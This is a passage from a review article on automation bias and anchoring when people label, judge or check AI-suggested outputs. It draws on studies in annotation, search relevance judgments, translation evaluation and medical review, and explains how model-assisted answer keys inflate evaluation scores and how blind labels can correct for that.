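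Beck, Lee and colleagues also report data that may show convergence, though they do not discuss it as bias. The model's most common error was to label unrelated tweets as comments. Students who saw its suggestions labeled 41.5% of new tweets as comments and 32.7% as unrelated, compared with 34.6% and 40.1% for students who worked without suggestions. The groups saw different random tweets and had only seven members each, so personal habits may explain the gap. The experts had used "comment" even more often, so the higher share of comments among students who saw suggestions could also be an improvement.

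One student accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second per tweet. The researchers removed this student's labels as faulty, which was sensible for the dataset but excluded the clearest case of blind adoption from the evidence on bias.

### Faster work on ambiguous videos

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a video pilot that used an even more subjective task. Eighteen university volunteers divided surveillance-style footage into events, named each event, and marked it as normal or abnormal. Each person labeled five videos from scratch and five with a model's proposed segments and labels already on the timeline.

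The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds. Drawing segments on a timeline is tedious, and a rough draft removes much of that work. Suggestions for the vaccine quotes saved no time, probably because raters still had to read the whole quote and were spared only a few clicks.

The volunteers relabeled half of the proposed segments and left only 24% unchanged. But they deleted none, so even those who revised heavily kept the model's outline as their starting point, as Tversky and Kahneman's account of insufficient adjustment would predict.

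To see whether suggestions had pulled people away from human opinion, Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's work with a consensus for that video. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, assisted work scored .64 and unassisted work .63. But the consensus combined all six people's annotations of a video, and three of the six had worked with suggestions, according to an earlier version of the paper (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025). If those three had moved together towards the model, they would have pulled the consensus with them. A consensus of the three unassisted people would have been a much better test. In the 2026 version, the researchers are careful to report only that they observed no large shift, and they don't claim that anchoring was absent.

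### Why the studies seem to disagree

Agreement among raters rose in all four of the main studies, including the two with reassuring conclusions:

| Study | Raters | Quality of suggestions | Agreement, alone and assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | 350 crowdworkers | F1 of .47 against unaided raters | All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels, then 28–38% |
| Akter and colleagues | 6 expert analysts | F1 of about .6 against unaided analysts | Kappa .57, then .71 |
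| Beck, Lee and colleagues | 21 students | 97% right on test tweets | Kappa .48, then .78 |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | 18 volunteers | Not measured; raters relabeled half | .62, then .67 on the chance-corrected scale |

So the findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. What differs is mostly whether the convergence was good.

Suggestion quality explains much of this. The students converged on labels that were nearly all correct, so accuracy rose along with agreement. The video volunteers often found the suggestions wrong, and they converged least. The vaccine raters saw plausible suggestions that often differed from what people chose alone, and on average they rated them between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful. Suggestions can change a dataset most when they are plausible but differ from people's own views.

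The tweets were also hard to classify, which weakens subjectivity as an explanation. All four experts chose the same label for only slightly more than half of them. The form of the question may matter more, though no one has tested this directly. Tweet labelers had to pick one of four options, so accepting a bad suggestion meant giving up a better label. Those labeling vaccine quotes could add a suggested theme and keep all their own choices, which made a doubtful extra label easy to accept.

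Expertise doesn't seem to fully protect raters from anchoring, since the school-plan analysts moved almost 19 points towards the model. But Beck, Lee and colleagues cite three earlier studies of expert annotators that found no measurable bias. A specialist applying firm criteria in a narrow field probably has stronger grounds for rejecting a suggestion than an analyst deciding what counts as "curriculum".

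Small samples weaken the reassuring results more than the worrying ones. A study with 6, 18 or 21 people can detect a large increase in agreement, but if it finds no shift in labels, that is weak evidence that none occurred. The largest of the four experiments, which was also preregistered, found the clearest convergence.

### Agreement without accuracy

Raters who copy the same suggestion agree even when it is wrong, and the adoption rate $a$ gives a way to calculate how much this inflates agreement. Suppose each of two raters adopts the suggestion on a share $a$ of items, chosen at random. Let $u$ be how often their unaided answers match each other, and $m$ how often an unaided answer matches the suggestion. Then

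$$\text{agreement}=a^2+2a(1-a)\,m+(1-a)^2\,u$$

The first term is the share of items on which both adopt, and there they agree whatever the suggestion is.

Suppose two labels are equally common and two raters are each right 75% of the time, with unrelated errors. Working alone, they agree on 62.5% of items, a kappa of .25. If both see the same suggestion, chosen by coin flip, and each adopts it on half of the items, kappa rises to .31 while accuracy falls to 62.5%. If each adopts it on 80% of items, kappa reaches .65, which many teams would be happy to report, but accuracy falls to 55%, barely better than guessing.

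Real model suggestions are much more accurate than coin flips. Still, Schroeder and colleagues argue that anyone who treats agreement among assisted raters as a sign of reliability needs a separate reason to believe that the model applies the labels more correctly than people do. A rise in kappa alone is not such a reason, but Beck, Lee and colleagues' expert labels provided one for their test tweets.

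### When disagreement was worth keeping

Sometimes raters disagree because one of them was careless, and losing that disagreement does no harm. In other cases, the item allows more than one reading. One of the tweets was a complaint about a colleague who came to the office with flu symptoms. It supports social distancing only by implication, so a reader could reasonably label it as support or as a neutral comment. If three raters out of five choose "support", the split shows that the tweet is ambiguous. If all five accept the suggestion "comment", people using the labels can't see that ambiguity.

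*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) argues that even one person's inconsistency can be informative. When an expert relabels the same text over time, the divisions between segments stay stable but the labels vary, partly because some segments have more than one legitimate reading. The paper suggests that supposedly human labels look like a model's work if they are as stable as the divisions.

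The distinction between where an event starts and what it means also applies to the video pilot. With suggestions, people's end times for the same event varied by about 40% less, and losing that variation would matter to few users of the data. It is less clear whether people still disagreed about what events meant. Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the variety of labels with entropy, which is higher when labels are more evenly spread. Entropy was almost the same with suggestions (1.17) as without (1.18). But they pooled the labels across each video, so entropy can be high even when nobody disagrees, for example if everyone marks the first half as normal and the second half as abnormal. A better measure would compare the labels that different people gave to the same moment.

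If a project stores only the majority label for each item, suggestions harm it only when they change which label wins, as they did for "Basing decisions on data". They can do much more harm to a project that keeps every vote to study how people disagree about what counts as hateful or abnormal. Its records will contain many near-unanimous votes, with no way to tell which items raters would have disputed without suggestions.

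## Scores inflated by answer keys made with a model's help

When researchers score a model against labels that it suggested and people approved, they compare the model with itself on every label that a rater adopted without judging the item. GPT-4's F1 on the vaccine quotes rose this way.

The adoption rate $a$ gives the size of the effect. If unaided raters agree with the model on a share $m$ of items, then

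$$\text{measured agreement}=a+(1-a)\,m$$

If $m$ is 60% and the adoption rate is 0.5, measured agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, though the model has not changed. Disagreement falls from 40% to 20%, and the proportional drop always equals the adoption rate. A project that knows both disagreement rates can therefore roughly estimate how often its raters adopted suggestions.

An answer key made with a model's help can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an older model agrees with unaided raters on 60% of items, and a newer model agrees with them on 70% and with the older model on 65%. If half the labels in a key are the older model's answers and the other half are what unaided raters would have chosen, the newer model scores 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 70, or 67.5%. The older model scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60, or 80%, and so wins by 12.5 points despite agreeing less often with unaided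 raters.

The higher score may be at least as accurate as the lower one, because unaided raters make mistakes too. But it would be the same whether the suggestions raters adopted were right or wrong, so the score alone can't show which is more accurate.

### Three answer keys for the same sentences

The clearest test comes from grammatical annotation. From the early 1990s, many projects built datasets of analysed sentences by having people correct a program's output. Early experiments for the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of analysed English, found this faster, more consistent and more accurate than annotating from scratch. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested the practice in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, using 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Annotators give each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between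 the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" is a noun that depends on "need" as its object.

Five MIT students did the work, all with months of experience at it. For each sentence, the researchers assigned them roles at random:

1. One student analysed the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected the result. This gave the human-made key.
2. A third corrected the output of a program called Turbo.
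3. A fourth corrected the output of a rival program, RBG.
4. The fifth ranked the three corrected versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which.

The students who made corrections did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis in front of them. To approve a line they had to delete a # sign from it, a device meant to stop them approving analyses passively. The researchers then scored both programs against all three keys, counting a word as correct if the program had found both the word it depends on and the relation:

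| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The programs tie on the human-made key. A researcher with only the second key would report that Turbo was four points better, and one with only the third would report nearly the reverse.

Comparing two programs also separates two kinds of bias. Turbo's lead on its own key reflects a pull towards Turbo in particular, because anything the programs have in common would have helped RBG just as much. RBG's rise from 82.1% to 84.9%, on a key made without its help, reflects a pull towards analyses that both programs tend to give and people don't.

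The adoption formula accounts for most of that second rise. Turbo's disagreement with the key fell by 39%, which implies an adoption rate of about 0.39. The two programs gave the same analysis to 87.3% of words, so they agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human-made key. RBG should then score 0.39 × 87.3 + 0.61 × 82.1, or 84.1%, and its observed score was 84.9%. When a key copies one program's choices, it also agrees more with any other program that makes similar choices. Taking suggestions from one model and scoring a different one therefore reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

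The students who ranked the versions usually preferred the human-made key. They chose it 62–64% of the time where it differed from the Turbo key, depending on the kind of label, and 57–61% of the time where it differed from the RBG key. The preference was strongest, at 74–85%, where a student had approved an analysis that only one of the programs had given. It fell to 52–58% where both programs had given the approved analysis. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people check the analyses on which several programs agree and do the rest from scratch. That is sensible if the programs make different mistakes, as these two often did. Modern language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

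Two people worked on each sentence of the human-made key, compared with one for each sentence of the others, so part of the preference for it may reflect the extra labour. A project with a fixed budget might still get better labels by correcting a program's output, but it would have to avoid using those labels to score that program.

Figures in the same paper suggest that such inflation may have existed for years. Two human analyses of the same newspaper sentences, each made and reviewed independently, agreed on 95.65% of part-of-speech labels. Programs had scored above 97% on standard tests of the same kind of text for more than a decade. Answer keys made by correcting a program's output would produce this gap, but so would programs that had learned the dataset's own conventions.

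### The dispute over relevance judgments

Search-engine researchers have argued about assisted answer keys more openly than most researchers. Many of them take part in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams submit ranked lists of passages for a set of queries, and trained assessors judge which passages are relevant. Judging a typical task takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

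*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers tested cheaper methods during the 2024 evaluation itself. UMBRELA, a tool built on GPT-4o, graded every passage. For 27 queries, assessors worked without it. For another 29, the tool removed passages it had graded irrelevant, and assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades. For the last 30, the tool removed passages in the same way, but assessors saw the rest grouped by grade, with a message identifying, for example, the passages the model had graded highly relevant.

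The researchers ranked 77 submissions using the human judgments, ranked them again using the tool's, and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = 1-2s$$

Here $s$ is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Computed for each query and then averaged, tau was .55 when assessors worked without the tool, .62 when the tool only removed passages, and .72 when assessors could see its grades. The last two procedures differ only in whether the grades were visible, so the rise from .62 to .72 is consistent with anchoring. But each condition used different queries, which may explain some of the rise.

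Averaged over all queries, tau was between .87 and .89 under every procedure, because disagreements on single queries largely cancel out. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the tool could replace assessors when the goal is to rank systems, and that paying people to check its grades brought no obvious benefit. If the checkers anchored on the tool's grades, we would expect checking to show no obvious benefit whether or not those grades were accurate.

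In a companion study, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) examined whether a cited passage supports a sentence in an AI-written answer. Assessors working from scratch matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time, and those who could see the label matched it 72% of the time. The researchers considered both figures promising for automatic judging. By the adoption formula, though, agreement would rise by the same amount if assessors who saw the label accepted it unexamined on 36% of items. Here too, the two groups judged different queries.

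Thakur and colleagues also had a new judge reassess 537 items on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. On items first judged from scratch, the new judge matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the assessor 31%. This is evidence against treating unaided labels as the truth. Assessors had sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. But the sample contained only disagreements, so it left out every item on which an assessor had accepted a mistake by GPT-4o, which is the kind of error anchoring causes. Berzak and colleagues' judges could find such errors because they had a separate human analysis to compare with the approved one.

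Soboroff (2024), a co-author of the 2024 study, argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that an answer key limits what an evaluation can measure. A system that is better than the key will sometimes give different answers and lose points for them. Human-made keys set this limit at human performance, while a model-made key sets it at the performance of a model that teams may already have built into their systems. Next year's better model will then look worse than this year's. A key made by people approving a model's answers has the same problem on the items where they adopted those answers, which is why the newer model in the example above lost.

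*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) points out that weak systems, which any method can tell apart, had raised the overall correlation between the LLM judge's rankings and those of human assessors. Among the best 20 systems, the two rankings disagreed about the order of 24% of pairs. One team had deliberately built a submission from the relevance judgments of GPT-4o, the model behind the judge, and it came fifth in the judge's ranking but 28th in the human one.

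Clarke and Dietz then re-sorted every team's results using UMBRELA's grades. This also improved the results by human judgment, so an honest team would have good reason to do it. But UMBRELA could no longer measure the improvement. Twelve systems scored above .95 out of 1 by its grades, but between .68 and .72 by human judgments. The simulation had no human approval step. Such a step would have prevented the inflation if assessors overruled the tool whenever it was wrong, but would have had no effect if they accepted every grade.

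Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call uncritical approval of a model's suggested labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". They propose measuring it either by comparing approved labels with fully manual ones or by planting wrong labels among the suggestions and rewarding assessors who catch them. Planting errors measures only how alert assessors are, so the comparison is needed to find how far the approved labels have moved the score.

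Having assessors work without a model has drawbacks too. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) gives the example of a document on diabetes and a query about child trafficking. An assessor may see no connection where a model could explain one, but a person is then needed to notice if the model invented it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an undated essay, warns against having people correct an AI judge, but says that unaided people are also poor at giving a long answer a single score under complicated rules. It recommends instead that people decide which facts a good answer needs and a model search for them.

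The 2025 evaluation moved partway towards separating human and automatic judgments. It made them separate conditions for both relevance and support, according to Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, but assessors still edited model-written lists of the facts that answers should contain. Another part of TREC that year moved away from this separation by having GPT-5 Mini fill in 7,961 missing labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) warns that the reliability of those labels still needs to be checked.

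### Translation errors marked in advance

The best case for assisted evaluation comes from machine translation. WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, asks people to mark the errors in each translation and then score it from 0 to 100. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 first marked likely errors in English-to-German translations by a dozen systems and one human. Then 21 professional translators corrected the marks and scored the translations themselves.

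With assistance, time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mostly because translators marked many more errors. They marked 0.45 errors per segment (about a sentence) when working alone and 1.63 with assistance, close to the 1.51 that GPT-4 had supplied. Time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes a later study that found a similar reduction in time, of up to 12%, along with better annotations.

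Zouhar and colleagues report low automation bias, based on several checks. Translators kept and removed GPT-4's marks and added their own at a steady rate, so they did not grow more trusting with practice. They could still have trusted GPT-4 too much from the start, so the researchers also damaged some translations with obvious nonsense, in one case adding the words "squirrels are never", and made sure GPT-4's marks did not cover it. Assisted translators marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted ones. But assisted translators scored the damaged version lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted ones. Right after a damaged translation, assisted translators accepted 73% of GPT-4's marks, down from 84% just before.

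These checks show that the translators were reading, but not how often they accepted a mark on a phrase that was fine, which is the more likely mistake with a tool designed to mark too much rather than too little. When translators could see GPT-4's marks, average scores dropped from 81.8 to 76.7, and the correlation between two translators' scores for the same segment rose from .38 to .53. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this to "priming" and count it as an advantage, though it is hard to tell priming from anchoring here. They also argue that the final scores are free of automation bias because people alone assigned them.

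The assisted scores tracked a separate set of expert annotations more closely, segment by segment, than the unassisted scores did, which is better evidence that assistance did no harm. But the assisted evaluation ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as did GPT-4's error marks on their own. The researchers say this indicates a bias towards systems built on the model that supplied the marks. Attentive translators can therefore produce scores that are good on average but still unfairly favour one system. The researchers recommend using two different models, and advise against using the method at all to judge automatic scoring tools.

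The paper also suggests skipping segments where GPT-4 marks no errors, which would save up to 24% of the budget. Translators added no error marks to 88% of those segments. But skipping a segment means treating it as error-free because GPT-4 marked nothing, which is safe only if GPT-4 misses few errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a newer version of the same tool and a rival tool covered only 36–49% of the errors that human annotators had marked, so unmarked segments in that data could contain many missed errors.

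The error marks in WMT's 2024 reference data, which *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) reuses as an answer key, come from people following the ordinary procedure, not the assisted one. Separate human marks make it possible to see how far automatic ones fall short. In WMT's 2025 test of error-marking tools, the best scored 9–13% on character-level F1, while human annotators scored 47%.

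### Correcting the score with blind labels

A project doesn't have to give up assisted labels to get an honest score. It can collect blind labels for a random subset of items and measure how much the assistance changed the result:

$$\text{corrected score}=\text{assisted score, all items}-\bigl(\text{assisted score}-\text{blind score}\bigr)_{\text{subset}}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% against assisted labels for 10,000 items. On 400 random items that also have blind labels, it scores 81% against the assisted labels and 61% against the blind ones. Subtracting that 20-point gap from the full-set score gives a corrected score of 60%. The subset has to be random, because a project that blind-labels only its easy items, or only those on which people overruled the model, will measure the wrong gap.

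The number of blind items determines the precision. For a model that agrees with blind labels on a share $p$ of $n$ items, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 items and 80% agreement, the 95% margin of error is ±3.9 points. Halving it would take 1,600 items. A sample of 400 is large enough to detect an inflation of 20 points, but it is usually too small to show which of two models is better when their scores differ by a couple of points.

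In the example, the blind labels alone give a score of 61% with a margin of ±4.8 points. Using the assisted labels as well can narrow the margin for the corrected score to about ±3.9, if they differ from the blind labels only where raters adopted a suggestion. But if different people did the two rounds and often disagreed for reasons unrelated to the suggestions, the correction adds noise. In the extreme case, where the blind labels' agreement with the model is uncorrelated with the assisted labels' agreement, the margin grows to ±6.2, and the project would do better to report the blind score alone.

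This correction works only if the raters who made the blind labels didn't see the model's suggestions. If the raters of the 400 items also saw suggestions and adopted them at the same rate, the gap in the brackets is about zero and the corrected score stays at 80%. If they adopted suggestions on only a quarter of items, the corrected score is 70%, still ten points too high. Adding more labels of this kind narrows the margin of error around the wrong score, so the result looks more trustworthy without being more accurate. More elaborate statistical corrections have the same weakness because they also estimate a model's errors from a sample of labels assumed to be free of those errors.

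Researchers can easily make this mistake while following good advice. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, tell researchers to set aside a carefully labeled subset for testing a model, and never to use it in prompts or training. They list several ways to obtain that subset, including having a strong model, ideally not the one under test, draft the labels and people verify them. Using a different model avoids biasing the key towards the tested model's own output, but the key can still inflate that model's score. RBG gained almost three points from a key that students had corrected from Turbo's output.

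Blind labels still contain ordinary human mistakes, as Thakur and colleagues' fresh judge found. When blind and assisted labels differ, researchers can't tell from the difference alone which is right. To find out, they can copy Berzak and colleagues' last step and have someone new choose between the two labels without being told where either came from.

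## Errors missed when people check AI-written work

Blind labels measure how far assistance has shifted a whole set of labels. They are less useful for studying how one person reviews one AI-written text that contains a mistake. For that, researchers need to know where the mistakes are, and the surest way is to insert them deliberately.

### How planted-error experiments work

Researchers start with AI outputs they believe to be correct, replace some with wrong ones that look just as plausible, and give reviewers the unmarked mixture. They then measure the catch rate (the share of planted errors that reviewers flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that reviewers flag). Both rates are needed because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. The emissions experiment reported the false-alarm rate as overcorrection, and reported undercorrection, which is 100%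 minus the catch rate.

Reviewers can notice an error without correcting it. If their job is to approve or edit the AI's text, an error they notice but leave in place does as much harm as one they miss. But if they give a separate rating, leaving it unchanged may be the right response to a bad suggestion.

Some researchers count an error as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents judged breast images, uses this rule. The rule leaves out people who rejected the suggestion and then made a different mistake, but it still includes anyone who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

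Measuring how many errors AI suggestions cause requires a comparison with people who never saw the suggestions. Suppose 60% of reviewers accept a wrong label suggested by the AI. If 55% of people who never saw the suggestion choose the same label, the suggestion accounts for about 5 of the 60 percentage points. If only 10% choose it, the suggestion accounts for about 50.

### Experts checking an AI judge of teaching videos

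EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*, 2026) recruited 12 experts with teaching experience to test whether people could tell when the system was wrong. The experts first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the system's output. In a second round, they saw its score and reasons for each item, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score.

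Dong and colleagues planted errors in the second round by changing some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that any scores had been altered. They discarded planted errors that an expert could not have verified from the video, which left 26.

The experts disagreed with planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Dong and colleagues stress a more favorable figure from the same data: a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both figures are accurate, but the 44% matters more for a project that relies on reviewers to raise objections.

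The value of human review also depends on how rare errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI scores are wrong, and reviewers object to 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They would raise 44 valid objections and 90 mistaken ones, so about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken. Someone would then have to sort the valid objections from the mistaken ones, and reviewers would still miss 56 errors.

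The experts revised their own scores 21% of the time when the AI score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize bad output without changing their ratings. But an expert who has already given a video a 4 has no reason to change it after seeing a planted 1. The similar rates also don't mean that experts treated good and bad output alike, because a correct AI score will often match the expert's own and leave nothing to revise, while a planted one is usually far from it.

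Missing an error did little damage in this study because the experts already had their own scores and could keep them. They failed to object to 56% of planted errors, but even if every revision had gone in the wrong direction, the errors would have affected only 21% of their ratings. If their job had been to approve or reject the AI's score, most of the planted errors would have ended up in the recorded scores.

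The experts scored the videos without AI in the first round, then again after seeing EduPanel's output. On items without planted errors, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Scoring the videos a second time may explain some of this gain, since no group did so without AI. One researcher also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 when measured against the experts' own first-round consensus instead.

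### Clinicians editing drafted replies to patients

Many health systems now use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician is supposed to correct each draft before it is sent. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages that came with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of these faulty drafts, and each of the four was missed by at least 13 physicians. One physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

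These figures are worrying for a review step meant to catch errors. But all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how often they would have made comparable mistakes when writing their own replies. The researchers also judged the physicians by the replies they sent, so a physician who noticed an omission but thought it unimportant counts as having missed it.

Clinicians in real clinics can also ignore the draft, and usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it. The drafts that matter for patient safety are therefore a small, carefully chosen group.

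Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, compared the AI drafts that clinicians used with those they didn't. They had a language model look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system, 132 of which clinicians had used. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused one. Used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, get the patient's name wrong or lack empathy. But a few subtler clinical errors were slightly more common in them, such as failing to say that a problem needed urgent attention (by 1.1 percentage points) or leaving out what to do if symptoms got worse (by 0.4 points).

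Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, with clinicians throwing out obviously bad drafts and letting subtle errors slip past. Their data fit that account but can't show that having a draft caused anyone to overlook an error:

- Clinicians chose which drafts to use. They may have used them mostly for certain kinds of message, and those messages may invite certain kinds of error.
- The model looked for errors in the drafts, not in the replies that clinicians sent, so a clinician may have added the missing advice before sending.
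- There was no comparison with replies written unaided.
- The used drafts contained only 36 errors in total, so one or two messages could produce differences this small.

The error labels are also unreliable. In 100 drafts that both a physician and the model reviewed, the physician found errors in 57 and the model flagged 36. Most of the gap was in clinical reasoning, the category that includes the subtle omissions.

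### Wrong readings of medical images

Studies of medical images come closer to isolating the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the same doctors can read the same images with and without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used suggestions from commercial software that marks aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Half of the scans contained at least one false mark that the software had made in ordinary use, typically on a harmless loop in a blood vessel.

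The effect was largest among the least experienced readers. Three residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology were certain that there was no aneurysm at the spot the AI falsely marked in 63% of their readings without AI, and in 23% with it. For three general radiologists, the figure fell from 60% to 47%, which could be chance. For three specialists, it was 63% both with and without AI. The residents also recommended a follow-up scan in 21 of 30 readings with the false marks, compared with 9 without.

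The residents also benefited most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that took it away from them to prevent false alarms would miss more aneurysms.

Some of the radiologists' comments show that people can act on an error even after noticing it. Two said they would feel obliged to recommend follow-up on a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk of overruling the software. Their recommendations would look like automation bias on record, although they had judged the image correctly.

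In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate in view. The model was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The clinical question is often whether the figure is above or below 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of that threshold when unaided moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, the AI's estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

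The 7% sounds low partly because the 560 estimates include cases where such a reversal was impossible, since the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate among the remaining cases must be higher. But experts who repeat an estimate after two weeks will sometimes cross the decision threshold without any help, and a second unaided round would have shown how often. When there was no time limit, AI reduced the average distance from the truth from 13.6 points to 11.7. Assistance can therefore improve estimates on average even when following the AI across a decision threshold does more harm than good.

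More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but the difference was modest. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance averaged about 0.5. It fell by 0.06 with each of three steps up in experience, from under five years to over fifteen. Pathologists relied on the AI more when they felt more confident in their assisted answer, so asking reviewers how confident they are would be a poor way to find the judgments that need a second look.

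*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger effects among 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. The researchers made up the suggested ratings and presented them as coming from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% with a correct suggestion to 20% with a wrong one, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

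These figures compare readers' accuracy after correct suggestions with their accuracy after wrong ones, not with their accuracy when unassisted. Because correct suggestions raise accuracy and wrong ones lower it, the gap exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals that did include an unassisted baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

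### Plausible errors in reports of illegal content

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must let users report illegal posts, and users must explain why a post is illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built an imitation social network to test whether AI could help. Their 450 participants, recruited online in Germany, looked through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and picked the provision of German law that each illegal post broke. One group saw a single provision highlighted with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and the third worked unaided. In both assisted groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

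When the AI gave a single suggestion, participants chose the right provision 86.7% of the time if the AI was right and 46.0% if it was wrong. When it gave arguments for and against, they chose correctly 82.0% and 74.0% of the time. The format may not fully explain the smaller drop in accuracy, because the errors also differed. The single-suggestion group saw the wrong answer highlighted, while the other group saw only stronger arguments for the wrong provision, which is a weaker push toward the error.

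The wrong suggestions were of three kinds: closely related provisions, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred; related provisions that were too broad; and irrelevant ones, such as data forgery. The closely related ones did the most damage and the irrelevant ones the least. Independent coders rated participants' written reasons about equally good whether the AI had been right or wrong, so a supervisor who read only those reasons would have had trouble telling which reports to doubt.

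Sekwenz and colleagues compared the unaided group's explanations with the others' and found no reliable difference, but their accuracy comparisons cover only the two assisted groups. The adoption-rate model can supply a rough substitute, if people adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often:

$$a=\text{accuracy}_{\text{AI right}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{AI wrong}}\qquad \text{accuracy alone}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{AI wrong}}}{1-a}$$

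The same calculation works for the mammography readers:

| Reviewers | AI right | AI wrong | Estimated adoption rate | Estimated accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, single suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% | 0.41 | 78% |
| Users, arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 0.08 | 80% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 | 49% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 | 57% |
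| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 | 72% |

The researchers assigned users to the two groups at random, so the groups should be about equally accurate when working alone. The model's estimates of that accuracy are almost equal, which is some reason to trust the model here. The estimates for the radiologists are less reliable because they also depend on the assumption that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

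### Whether expertise protects

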